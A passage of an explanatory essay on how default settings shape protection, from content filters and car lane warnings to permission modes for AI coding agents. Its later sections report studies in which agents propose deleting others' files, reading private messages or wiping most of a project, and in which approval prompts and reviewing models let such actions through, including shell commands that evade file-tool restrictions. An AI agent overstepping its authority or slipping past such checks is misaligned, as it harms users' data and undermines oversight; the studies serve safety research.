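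The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the screen. In the basic version, with nothing selected in advance, 24% chose reduced content. When "All content types" was already selected, only 15% did. Displaying examples of sensitive content on the screen raised the share choosing reduced content to 29%. In the basic version, people had to click "Learn more" to see those examples, and only five of them did. The last two versions explained sensitive content in a short tutorial, which 73% of people skipped when they had the option.

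The Behavioural Insights Team ran a small follow-up experiment in which "Reduced sensitive content" was already selected, and 42% kept it. Because this group took part separately, comparing its 42% with the 15% is less reliable than comparing the original five groups with each other.

If the two figures are comparable, and nobody picks an option just because the other one was preselected, 15% of people choose reduced content and 58% choose all content regardless of which is preselected. The remaining 27% keep whichever option is preselected. When neither is preselected, about a third of them choose reduced content and the rest choose all content.

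Either default changes what some users see. Preselecting all content leaves about 9% of users with more sensitive posts than they would have picked, while preselecting reduced content leaves about 18% with fewer. If the wrong setting harms each user in the 9% more than twice as much as it harms each user in the 18%, reduced content is the better default. But people who keep whichever option is preselected may not lose much when it is the wrong one.

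People steered towards all content changed their setting no more often than other participants, although Shakhina and colleagues had expected them to regret their choice once they had seen the posts. Across all versions, 88% of participants kept their first choice. Of the rest, 320 switched to reduced content, most often because something had upset them, and 111 switched to all content, mostly out of curiosity. These changes raised the share with reduced content from 24% to about 30%.

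A second trial, reported in Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024), tested reminders. Everyone started with all content, and only 4% checked their settings without a reminder, while 17–23% did with one. A reminder that stressed how easy the change was worked better than one about taking control of the feed. But only 7–13% of those reminded ended up with reduced content, compared with the 24% who chose it when they had to pick a setting at sign-up.

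The Behavioural Insights Team concludes that most users do not have strong preferences about such settings and may prefer to skip a post or block an account. This is plausible for the mild content in these trials, which excluded the most extreme material for ethical reasons. It would not apply to Aisha, who saw a pregnancy announcement soon after a miscarriage, and a few people like her could easily go unnoticed in an average over thousands. The trials also lasted only minutes, and Shakhina and colleagues have more confidence in the differences between versions than in the exact percentages.

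### Broadband filters

In 2013, Britain's four largest broadband providers agreed with the government to offer a household filter that could block pornography, material about self-harm and other categories. They promised to ask every new customer about the filter, with it already selected. The British government's *Parents unaware of internet filters says report* explains that anyone who just clicked "next" would have it on.

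Silicon UK's *Ofcom Reports On Successful Implementation Of ‘Porn Filters’* gives Ofcom's 2014 figures for new customers. ISPreview's June 2015 figures cover new and existing customers together.

| Provider | New customers with the filter, 2014 | New and existing customers, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |
| Virgin Media | 4% | 12.4% |
| BT | 5% | 6% |

Preselecting the filter did not ensure high take-up. Some customers must have deselected it, and others never saw the question. SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* notes that Virgin Media asked only about 35% of its new customers. The filter stayed off for anyone who never saw the screen, so the true default was "off" even though the box was already ticked.

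In January 2015, Sky began emailing customers who had joined before its filter existed, and it switched the filter on for those who did not reply. The account holder could change the settings or turn the filter off the first time anyone in the home tried to open a blocked site. Sky (2015) reports that 70% of the customers it contacted were using some form of filtering by the end of the year, and 62% were using parental controls. It put the share at 5–10% for the other large providers, which asked customers whether they wanted a filter but did not switch it on for those who ignored the question. Sky attributed the gap to people in a hurry ignoring emails and pop-ups even when they would like a filter.

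The gap between Sky and other providers overstates the effect of the default. Jackson (2015), in *Nearly Three Quarters of UK Sky Broadband Users Censor Adult Websites*, pointed out that an earlier version of Sky's 70% figure covered only customers who had not already made a choice. It therefore excluded anyone who had already rejected the filter and probably over-represented people who ignore emails. The 30–40% figure for all Sky customers is a fairer comparison, and is still more than twice any other provider's share.

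Low take-up elsewhere may also mean that many homes had no use for a filter. BT estimated that 36% of its households with children had switched its filter on, compared with 6% of all its customers, according to a BBC story archived by News Sniffer. These figures are hard to reconcile, because they imply that at most one BT customer in six had children at home, whereas more than a quarter of British households do. But if families really were much more likely to use the filter, many BT customers were choosing according to need. Some of Sky's extra users, by contrast, were probably adults living without children who had never noticed that the filter was on.

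According to the same story, the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for internet freedom, criticised Sky's approach. In 2014 the group had claimed that British providers' filters blocked one in five websites, including political and feminist blogs. A strict default can also harm third parties. Although people who run into a block can turn off the filter, the owner of a wrongly blocked blog cannot change the settings in other people's homes.

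### Defaults for teenagers

Teenagers respond to defaults too, though many reject them. For Ofcom's *Testing user controls with children* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team had 2,403 British children aged 13 to 17 sign up to a mock video platform. They could choose to see everything or ask the platform not to recommend harmful content. When neither option was preselected, 51% or 54% chose the safer one, depending on which was listed first. When the safer option was preselected, 69% kept it.

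One version added a message that harmful videos would not appear in the feed but would still be available on the platform. Only 63% then kept the safer option, and the drop was entirely among boys, from 68% to 55%. The message may have made the protection look pointless or reminded them of what they were missing. Children who chose to see everything mostly wanted to know what was on the platform, and about a third did not want to miss what their friends were seeing. One wrote that the safer option is "for babies."

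Meta, which owns Instagram, reports higher figures from real accounts. It puts all teenagers on Instagram into accounts with built-in restrictions. Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* states that 97% of Americans aged 13 to 15 have stayed in them. In October 2025 the company added a content setting modelled on films rated for ages 13 and over, first in four countries. According to Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026), nine in ten teenagers have kept it.

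These figures are poor evidence that teenagers like the restrictions, or even that they leave them on out of inertia. Under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen any of the restrictions, and nobody under 18 can choose the less strict content setting without it. The 97% includes teenagers who are content with the restrictions, teenagers whose parents refused to loosen them and teenagers who were afraid to ask. It leaves out those who avoided the restrictions by claiming to be adults, although Meta uses AI to look for them. A better measure of free choice would be how many 16- and 17-year-olds kept the restrictions they could loosen themselves.

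OpenAI has a similar control for its chatbot. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* explains that the setting makes the chatbot more cautious about gore, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, among other things. Who can change it depends on the account:

- Adults can turn it on or off in their settings.
- Teenagers have it on by default and cannot turn it off.
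- Parents who have linked their account to their child's may be able to turn it off for the child, but other protections for teenagers remain.
- Schools and other organisations can fix it for everyone in their workspace.

If ChatGPT predicts that a user may be under 18, it can apply the teenage settings even if the user has given an adult's date of birth. An adult mistaken for a minor has to verify their age to remove those settings. The default for many users therefore depends on a detector that misses some minors and wrongly flags some adults.

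When OpenAI identifies that a teenage user has turned 18, it automatically turns the setting off, though the user can turn it back on. If young adults behave like the participants in the WeConnect trial, most will leave it off. Many would then move to weaker protection without choosing it, including some who would have kept the stricter setting if OpenAI had left it on.

### Lane warnings that drivers leave on

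People often don't notice content filters, but drivers hear or feel a lane warning many times a week. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports on the settings of 2,384 cars, which observers checked when owners brought them in for service at ten dealerships around Washington, DC, between August and October 2023. The study covered only systems that keep the driver's last setting when the car restarts.

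IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that lane departure prevention was on in 87% of the cars studied, compared with 51% in a similar study in 2016. In the report, Cox attributes the rise partly to new designs, which annoy drivers much less and take slightly more effort to switch off. Drivers could still turn the systems off, so this looks like a large gain in protection without any loss of choice.

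The main change was that most systems now steer. A system that only warns leaves the driver to correct the car's course, while lane departure prevention nudges the car back. After adjustment for the make of car and other differences, cars that could steer were 54% more likely to have the system on. But this figure relies on just 22 cars that could only warn. The system was on in all 12 Mazdas among them but in only one of the 10 Hyundais. The 2016 study is better evidence on this point, because more than half of its cars could only warn. In that study, cars that could steer were 35% more likely to have the system on.

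The type of alert probably matters as well. As with General Motors' vibrating seats, drivers seem to tolerate vibration better than beeps.

| Make | Cars | Lane system on | Main lane alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | 718 | 99% | vibration or sound, as the driver prefers |
| Volvo | 724 | 93% | vibrating steering wheel |
| Ford | 325 | 78% | vibrating steering wheel |
| Honda | 374 | 75% | vibrating steering wheel, then sound |
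| Hyundai | 202 | 63% | sound |
| Kia | 41 | 56% | sound |

The table also shows a weakness in the comparison with 2016. The researchers deliberately spent more time at Mazda and Volvo dealerships, so those two makes account for 60% of the sample, and almost all of their drivers had the system on. Without them, the share with the system on falls from 87% to 73%. The cars had also changed: 99% could steer in 2023, compared with only 44% in 2016. The rise therefore does not show that drivers have come to like the old warnings. However, Cox and colleagues find that use of lane departure prevention rose within Ford, Honda and Volvo, so the mix of makes cannot explain the whole increase.

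If the improvement comes from better technology, that supports the argument for reducing nuisance. By removing the most irritating alerts, a maker can persuade people to keep protection they would otherwise turn off, without removing the off switch. The maker may also have improved the detector, which can reduce both misses and false alarms.

Lane systems were on in 93% of cars where drivers had to go through a settings menu to turn them off and in 81% of cars with a button. After adjustment, the system was 15% more likely to be on in cars with a menu. Some drivers presumably meant to turn it off but never did, and others may not have found the menu. These drivers have more protection, but the maker cannot assume they approve of the system. They may also learn to ignore the alerts if they find them annoying.

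### Speed alerts and factory settings

Of the 1,214 cars with a speed warning system, 70% had the visual alert on. Of the 763 that could also make a sound, only 14% had the sound on. In Reagan and Cicchino's survey, 61% of drivers expected to keep an audible speed warning on. These drivers may have overestimated their patience, but a driver who would leave an alert on will not necessarily look for a way to turn it on when it is off.

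Factory settings seem to explain part of the difference between makes in how many drivers use speed warnings. According to a 2017 Mazda manual, the car displays the speed limit by default, with the warnings off. If this was true of all the Mazdas in the study, most drivers had kept the default, since 77% had only the display on, 22% had the visual warning and 2% had the sound. Three of five Honda models came with the visual warning on, and 78% of Honda drivers had it on.

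The 14% therefore describes mainly Volvos and Mazdas, which made up nearly all the cars that could make a sound, and it can't be generalized to all audible alerts. Among the Hyundais and Kias, 16 of 19 had the sound on. That sample is too small to prove much, but these drivers evidently put up with audible alerts, which most Volvo and Mazda owners did not have on.

IIHS suggests delivering cars with the audible alert on, but setting it to sound only at 5 or 10 mph over the limit. It also suggests using a percentage instead of a fixed number. In Cox and colleagues' example, an alert set at 11% over the limit would sound at about 28 mph on a 25 mph street, where a fixed tolerance of 10 mph would allow 35. On a 70 mph motorway, it would not sound until almost 78. Drivers would hear fewer alerts on fast roads, where many find them pointless, without losing protection near pedestrians.

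### Accounts and sign-in

In computer security, a default can determine the setting for almost everyone, even when most people don't know there is a choice. Windows Vista introduced User Account Control, which requires the user's permission before a program makes important changes. Windows also offers standard accounts, whose limited rights reduce the damage that malware running in them can do. But the first account on a new computer is an administrator account, and many owners never create another.

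Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010), in *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?*, observed and interviewed 45 users. All 45 used an administrator account, but 91% did not know its risks or the benefits of a standard account, so their use of one does not show that they had all accepted those risks. User Account Control prompts did not make up for the weak default, since 69% of participants did not use the feature correctly. A prompt that is on by default gives little protection to someone who approves it without reading it, whether from approval fatigue or because its meaning is unclear.

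In 2021 Google began turning on two-factor authentication, which it calls two-step verification, by default for people who had not asked for it. Kim (2022) reports in *Making you safer with 2SV* that the company had done this for over 150 million people and that compromised accounts among them fell by 50%.

It is unclear what Google compared. Kim's wording suggests the same accounts before and after, but SC Media's *Google mandatory two step verification cut compromises in half* reports that these accounts were half as likely to be compromised as accounts that Google had not enrolled. In that case, selection could explain part of the difference, even though Google chose the accounts. HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) mentions that Google began with accounts that were already suitably configured. Their owners may have been more careful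 than average. If those accounts would have been compromised 20% less often than the others anyway, two-step verification reduced the risk by 37.5%, not 50%. That would still be substantial protection from a change that required no decision from the user.

Google did not report how many people turned the second step off. Microsoft switched on its "security defaults", which include a second proof of identity, for 20 million customers with free accounts for organisations, and reported that 94% kept them. An administrator usually makes that decision for everyone in the organisation, so the figure is weak evidence of what individual employees would have done.

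Weinert (2022) explains in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that Microsoft extended these defaults to existing customers because more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked the second step. Microsoft now requires the second step for all users of Azure, its cloud computing service. Such a requirement is easier to introduce when nearly everyone has kept the default, because few people have to change anything. It also adds less protection in that case, unless the few who opted out carry much of the risk.

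### Agreement or inertia

People may have good reasons to keep a default. The maker knows more than most users about how often things go wrong, so accepting its recommendation can be sensible even for someone who has not studied the options. In the WeConnect trial, 48% of those who kept their setting said it was the right option for them, and another common reason was that the content matched their expectations. On this view, a default saves people the effort of selecting a setting they would have chosen anyway.

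However, people's explanations are not enough to establish this. In the children's trial, preselecting the safer option raised its share from 54% to 69%, or by 15 children in every 100. Only 14% of the children who kept it gave the default as a reason, or about 10 in every 100 children shown the preselected option. So at least a third of the children swayed by the default gave only other reasons, such as disliking harmful content. These answers may be sincere, but the same children might have given equally sincere reasons for the opposite choice.

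Changing a setting takes effort, so people may keep a default only because changing it doesn't seem worth the trouble. A maker can learn more from their choice to keep it when they often notice the setting and can easily change it. Drivers in the General Motors study triggered the lane warning so often that those who left it on were regularly reminded they could turn it off. A broadband customer who has never encountered a blocked page has had no such reminder about the filter.

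The best test would be to randomly assign new users a strict or a lax default and follow them for a year. If both groups ended up with much the same mix of settings, the default would have mattered only at the start. If they stayed as far apart as 42% and 15%, the default would still be determining the setting for about a quarter of users. The company should also ask users whether they know which setting they have, since a lasting gap could mean that they are satisfied with either setting or that they have forgotten they had a choice.

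A quicker test would be to take a random sample of people who had kept the default for several months, show them what it had blocked or let through, and make them choose again with no option preselected. If nearly all of them picked the same setting, the maker could reasonably call it their choice. The review at the end of the WeConnect trial came close to this, but participants had seen only 24 posts, and the screen asked whether they wanted to keep what they already had.

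## Whether a stricter setting protects in practice

A stricter setting, whether chosen or kept as the default, protects people better only if it stops more danger than the alternatives. This is nearly certain with a collision warning, because the Early setting sounds at least as soon as Medium would, but less certain with an AI agent. Manual approval looks stricter than automated review because the agent has to wait for the user's consent, but the protection depends on how people respond to prompts. Several experiments in 2026 measured those responses.

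### One dangerous command

Before making automated review the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared it with people reading permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

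Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Automated review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to the automated review would have stopped few extra commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that automated review let through, so the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The table also suggests that a reviewing model protects better by blocking an action than by asking the user about it. If the model had passed its 937 suspicious commands to the testers, and they had read them no more carefully than before, they would have approved 800. People would probably look harder at a prompt marked as suspicious, but the experiment did not test this.

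Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the refusal rate for automated review stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Fatigue during the session also cannot explain most of the misses, because five in six testers approved the command even when it came early.

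The testers had no files or customers to lose, and a developer working on a company's live database might have read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. It does not report how often the testers or the automated review stopped harmless commands in these sessions. This matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Automated review is not that strict, since it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test, but that test used different actions.

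The software developer Simon Willison accepted that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about protection against malicious instructions.

If the experiment's rates held in ordinary use, people who switched from prompts to automated review would have to let the agent attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions to cancel the benefit (910 misses with prompts against 116 with automated review). The room for risk compensation would be much smaller if users caught half of the dangerous actions themselves. Anthropic had earlier called the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who actually reads every prompt. The experiment does not contradict this, because it measured what testers typically did,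 not what a careful reader can do. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under automated review. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

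These percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of sessions under automated review, perhaps because the automated ones ran longer. If all the serious harm was in flagged sessions, it would have occurred in 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of automated ones, so automated review would look slightly worse. Anthropic does not report how often each kind of session was flagged. Longer sessions could also make the comparison unfair to automated review, because an agent that does more work has more chances to cause harm.

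Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommended manual approval for high-stakes systems, where a mistake is more likely to cause severe damage. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if the approval prompts worked well. Salerno and colleagues found that trust, fatigue and hurry affect how closely people monitor an agent, and these could also influence which mode people choose.

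Some harmful actions in manual sessions may never have triggered a prompt, because many users had written broad rules allowing shell commands to run without one. These rules apply under manual approval, but automated review ignores them so that it can check the commands. The 6.3% may therefore partly reflect prompts that users had switched off rather than approved.

### Limits the user never stated

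The commands in Anthropic's experiment were obviously dangerous. Automated review does much worse when an action is wrong only because of something the user has not mentioned. Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested such cases in Claude Code, Codex and another programming agent, Qwen Code, for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). Each agent attempted 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but did not say that it could delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the automated review approved.

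During these tasks, automated review approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. It blocked harmless actions about as often as forbidden ones, so there was no clear sign that it distinguished between them. Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the same actions, with and without a sentence stating the limits.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, limits unstated | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, limits unstated | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
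|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both misses and false alarms, which moving a threshold cannot do. The reviewing models had lacked the information they needed, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Stronger models did not reliably help. One appeared to miss almost nothing in Claude Code, but only because it refused to give a verdict in the detailed second check and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

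The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so these miss rates do not apply to ordinary use. There were also few forbidden actions, especially for Claude Code, where the same 24 actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses on three occasions. But Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own tests. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

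Users know whose files the agent may delete, so they might have caught some of these actions by reading the prompts, but Yang and colleagues did not test this with people. When they ran all the tasks again with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 attempts. For this kind of mistake, a clear request may protect the user more than a stricter setting.

### Rules that people write for themselves

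People can also apply what they know by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this approach with manual approval and automated review. In the study, 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, a trip to the airport and some planning. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Of these, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

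One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model had reviewed the actions in advance, allowing 8 and sending 10 to the user, including all 7 excess ones. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Own rules |
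|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excess actions approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for differences between the actions and their order, the share of excess actions stopped was 20.1 percentage points lower with people's own rules than with approval of each action, and 14.5 points lower than with automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned some of the rule-writers later and not at random, but the results were similar without them.

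Most of the rules left the decision to participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". In this group, 148 excess actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

"Ask" was an understandable choice for most categories. Choosing "never" for all four would have blocked all 7 excess actions but also 6 of the 11 necessary ones. Private information was the exception. None of the tasks required it, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked any necessary actions. Participants could not know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for this category.

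It is less clear why the rule-writers approved so many more excess actions than the people who saw every prompt. Selection explains part of the gap in approval rates, since anyone who had chosen "never" no longer received the prompts they would probably have refused. But it cannot explain why the rule-writers stopped fewer excess actions overall. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, a form of risk compensation, but Yan did not ask for their reasons. In 56 cases, someone had said "never" to a similar action in questions before the task but later set an "ask" rule, and they approved the action in 24 of them.

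Approval was not always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, an unrequested call that many travellers would welcome. Yan measured whether actions went beyond the task but did not measure whether they did harm. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much protection they had.

### Why people stopped so few actions in one study and so many in another

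People who approved every action stopped 60% of the excess actions in Yan's experiment, but Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. A third experiment helps explain the gap. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file the agent asked to send contained the full invoice data. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

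| Study and prompt | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary command prompt | one per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, clearest prompt | 50% | 76% |
| Yan, plain description of each action | 39% | 60% |

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% in a simulated baggage check quadrupled the proportion of targets people missed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same problem in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed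 an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them on average. A majority vote among seven students did even worse, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

Part of this is a shift in people's own threshold. Take the hypothetical detector from the beginning, with harmless cases averaging 0 and dangerous ones 2, and imagine a person in its place. If a share π of cases is dangerous, the best threshold is

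x* = 1 + ½ ln[((1 − π) / π) × (C_fa / C_miss)]

The rarer the danger, the more suspicious a case has to look before it is worth stopping. The table shows how many dangers a person using the best threshold would miss.

| Share of cases that are dangerous | Missed if a miss is as bad as a false alarm | Missed if a miss is 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 54% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 90% | 16% |

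Someone who only wants to minimise mistakes should therefore miss most rare dangers. Missing them is a serious error when a miss does far more damage than a false alarm, as it would on a live database. Anthropic's testers lost nothing by missing the command, so their behaviour may have been closer to the middle column than a developer's would be. Higher stakes would probably help, but perhaps not enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but rarity influenced them more than reward did.

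The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others, including making people slow down and having them work in pairs. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback increased the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. Epping and colleagues found the same tradeoff among 290 people labelling cell images for prizes. When half the cells in the feedback images were cancerous instead of a fifth, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

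The maker of an AI agent could try something similar by occasionally showing a fake dangerous request and telling users at once if they approved it. This might keep users alert, but it would also add prompts, and users might refuse legitimate requests more often.

Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions in a little over two minutes, while Anthropic's testers could see more than 50 prompts before the dangerous one. But testers who saw the dangerous prompt early still stopped it only about 17% of the time, far below the 60% in Yan's experiment, so shorter sessions would not have closed the gap.

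**Clarity of the prompt.** Yan described actions in plain words, such as "Read your private messages", while Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. Hossain and colleagues show how much the wording can matter when rarity stays the same. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55% of harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and also adding the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps reduced it to 32.5%. Volunteers approved 24% with the clearest prompt, which contained the same facts as the log but stated their combined effect in one place, for example that the attachment came from the full invoice data. The drop from 32.5% to 24% could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each version.

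People also took longer to answer the clearest prompt, typically 33 seconds compared with 16 for the ordinary one, and they approved fewer harmless requests (86%, down from 92%). Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on the clearest version, so it is practical only where prompts are few.

**Attention.** Participants in Yan's experiment had only to supervise the assistant, whereas Anthropic's testers believed they were in a coding study. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied attention more closely by having 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. Some faults in the agent's code made an automatic check fail, while others passed it. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that passed the check. When they missed one, they still rated their certainty at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

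A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall people caught hidden faults about equally often before and after seeing a failure. If alertness fades that quickly, a user who sees dozens of harmless prompts will not be very alert when a dangerous one appears.

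These experiments differ in too many ways to say how much each cause contributed. A better test would show everyone the same dangerous request and separately vary the wording, the length of the session and how often harmful requests appear. Hossain and colleagues also recommend varying the last of these.

### Reports of damaged files

Experiments on what people might miss don't show what goes wrong in ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 described actual harm, and the rest described weaknesses or demonstrated ways to cause harm.

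Auto-approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, and prompts that did not tell the user enough contributed to 31. Such a prompt may ask permission to run a setup script without showing what the script does, so a user can read all of it and still not know what they are approving. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the product's safeguards contributed to 218. These counts overlap because a report could have several causes.

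The 80 reports make up 28% of the total, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the checks off. The similar shares don't show that auto-approve adds little danger, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and the session figure comes from one product in 2026. Many reports also describe weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone.

To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how many sessions ran in each mode and what share of accidents people reported. If auto-approve produced 80 reports in a million sessions and manual approval produced 80 in 10 million, auto-approve would have ten times the reported rate. If people were also five times as likely to report an accident under auto-approve, the true risk would be only twice as high. People might report auto-approve accidents less often because they blame themselves, or more often because the damage was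 spectacular, and even a large collection of reports cannot show which is the case.

The reports can still show how protection fails. In 77 cases, a restriction on the agent's built-in file tools did not cover commands run through the shell, so the setting protected less than users had reason to expect. One user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. An override limited to the duplicates might have prevented this. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described at least partly permanent damage.

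### What a strict setting has to deliver

A maker can call a setting strict because it asks more questions, but users will take "strict" to mean that less can go wrong. To justify that reading, the maker has to measure how many dangerous actions the setting stops when such actions are as rare as in ordinary work and users have other things to do. It also has to count the legitimate actions the setting blocks, since people will abandon a setting that gets in their way. Someone deciding between modes needs an estimate of how many dangerous actions they would catch themselves, because a careful reader may do far better than the 13.6% average in Anthropic's experiment. Fake dangerous requests in real sessions could provide that estimate.

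The setting also has to cover every route to the same harm. A rule against deleting files offers little protection if the agent can delete them with a different tool. And the product has to make clear what happens when its main check stops. Claude Code's automated review falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users may pay more attention to those prompts than to routine ones, but they have to decide just when the agent has repeatedly attempted actions that the reviewing model flagged as unsafe.

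Some protection does not depend on anyone's vigilance. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where data came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. In tests with one agent, it reduced the share of attacks that caused harm from 43% to 5%, and the agent still completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down only from 104. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in 8 of the 11 tasks that contained it, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, the user had fewer decisions to make and the agents succeeded as often as before.

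Neither system has a track record in everyday use, and holding back changes cannot undo a leak. But it does let a user who misses a problem at first recover a deleted file, whereas a prompt provides no way to do so once the user has clicked "approve".
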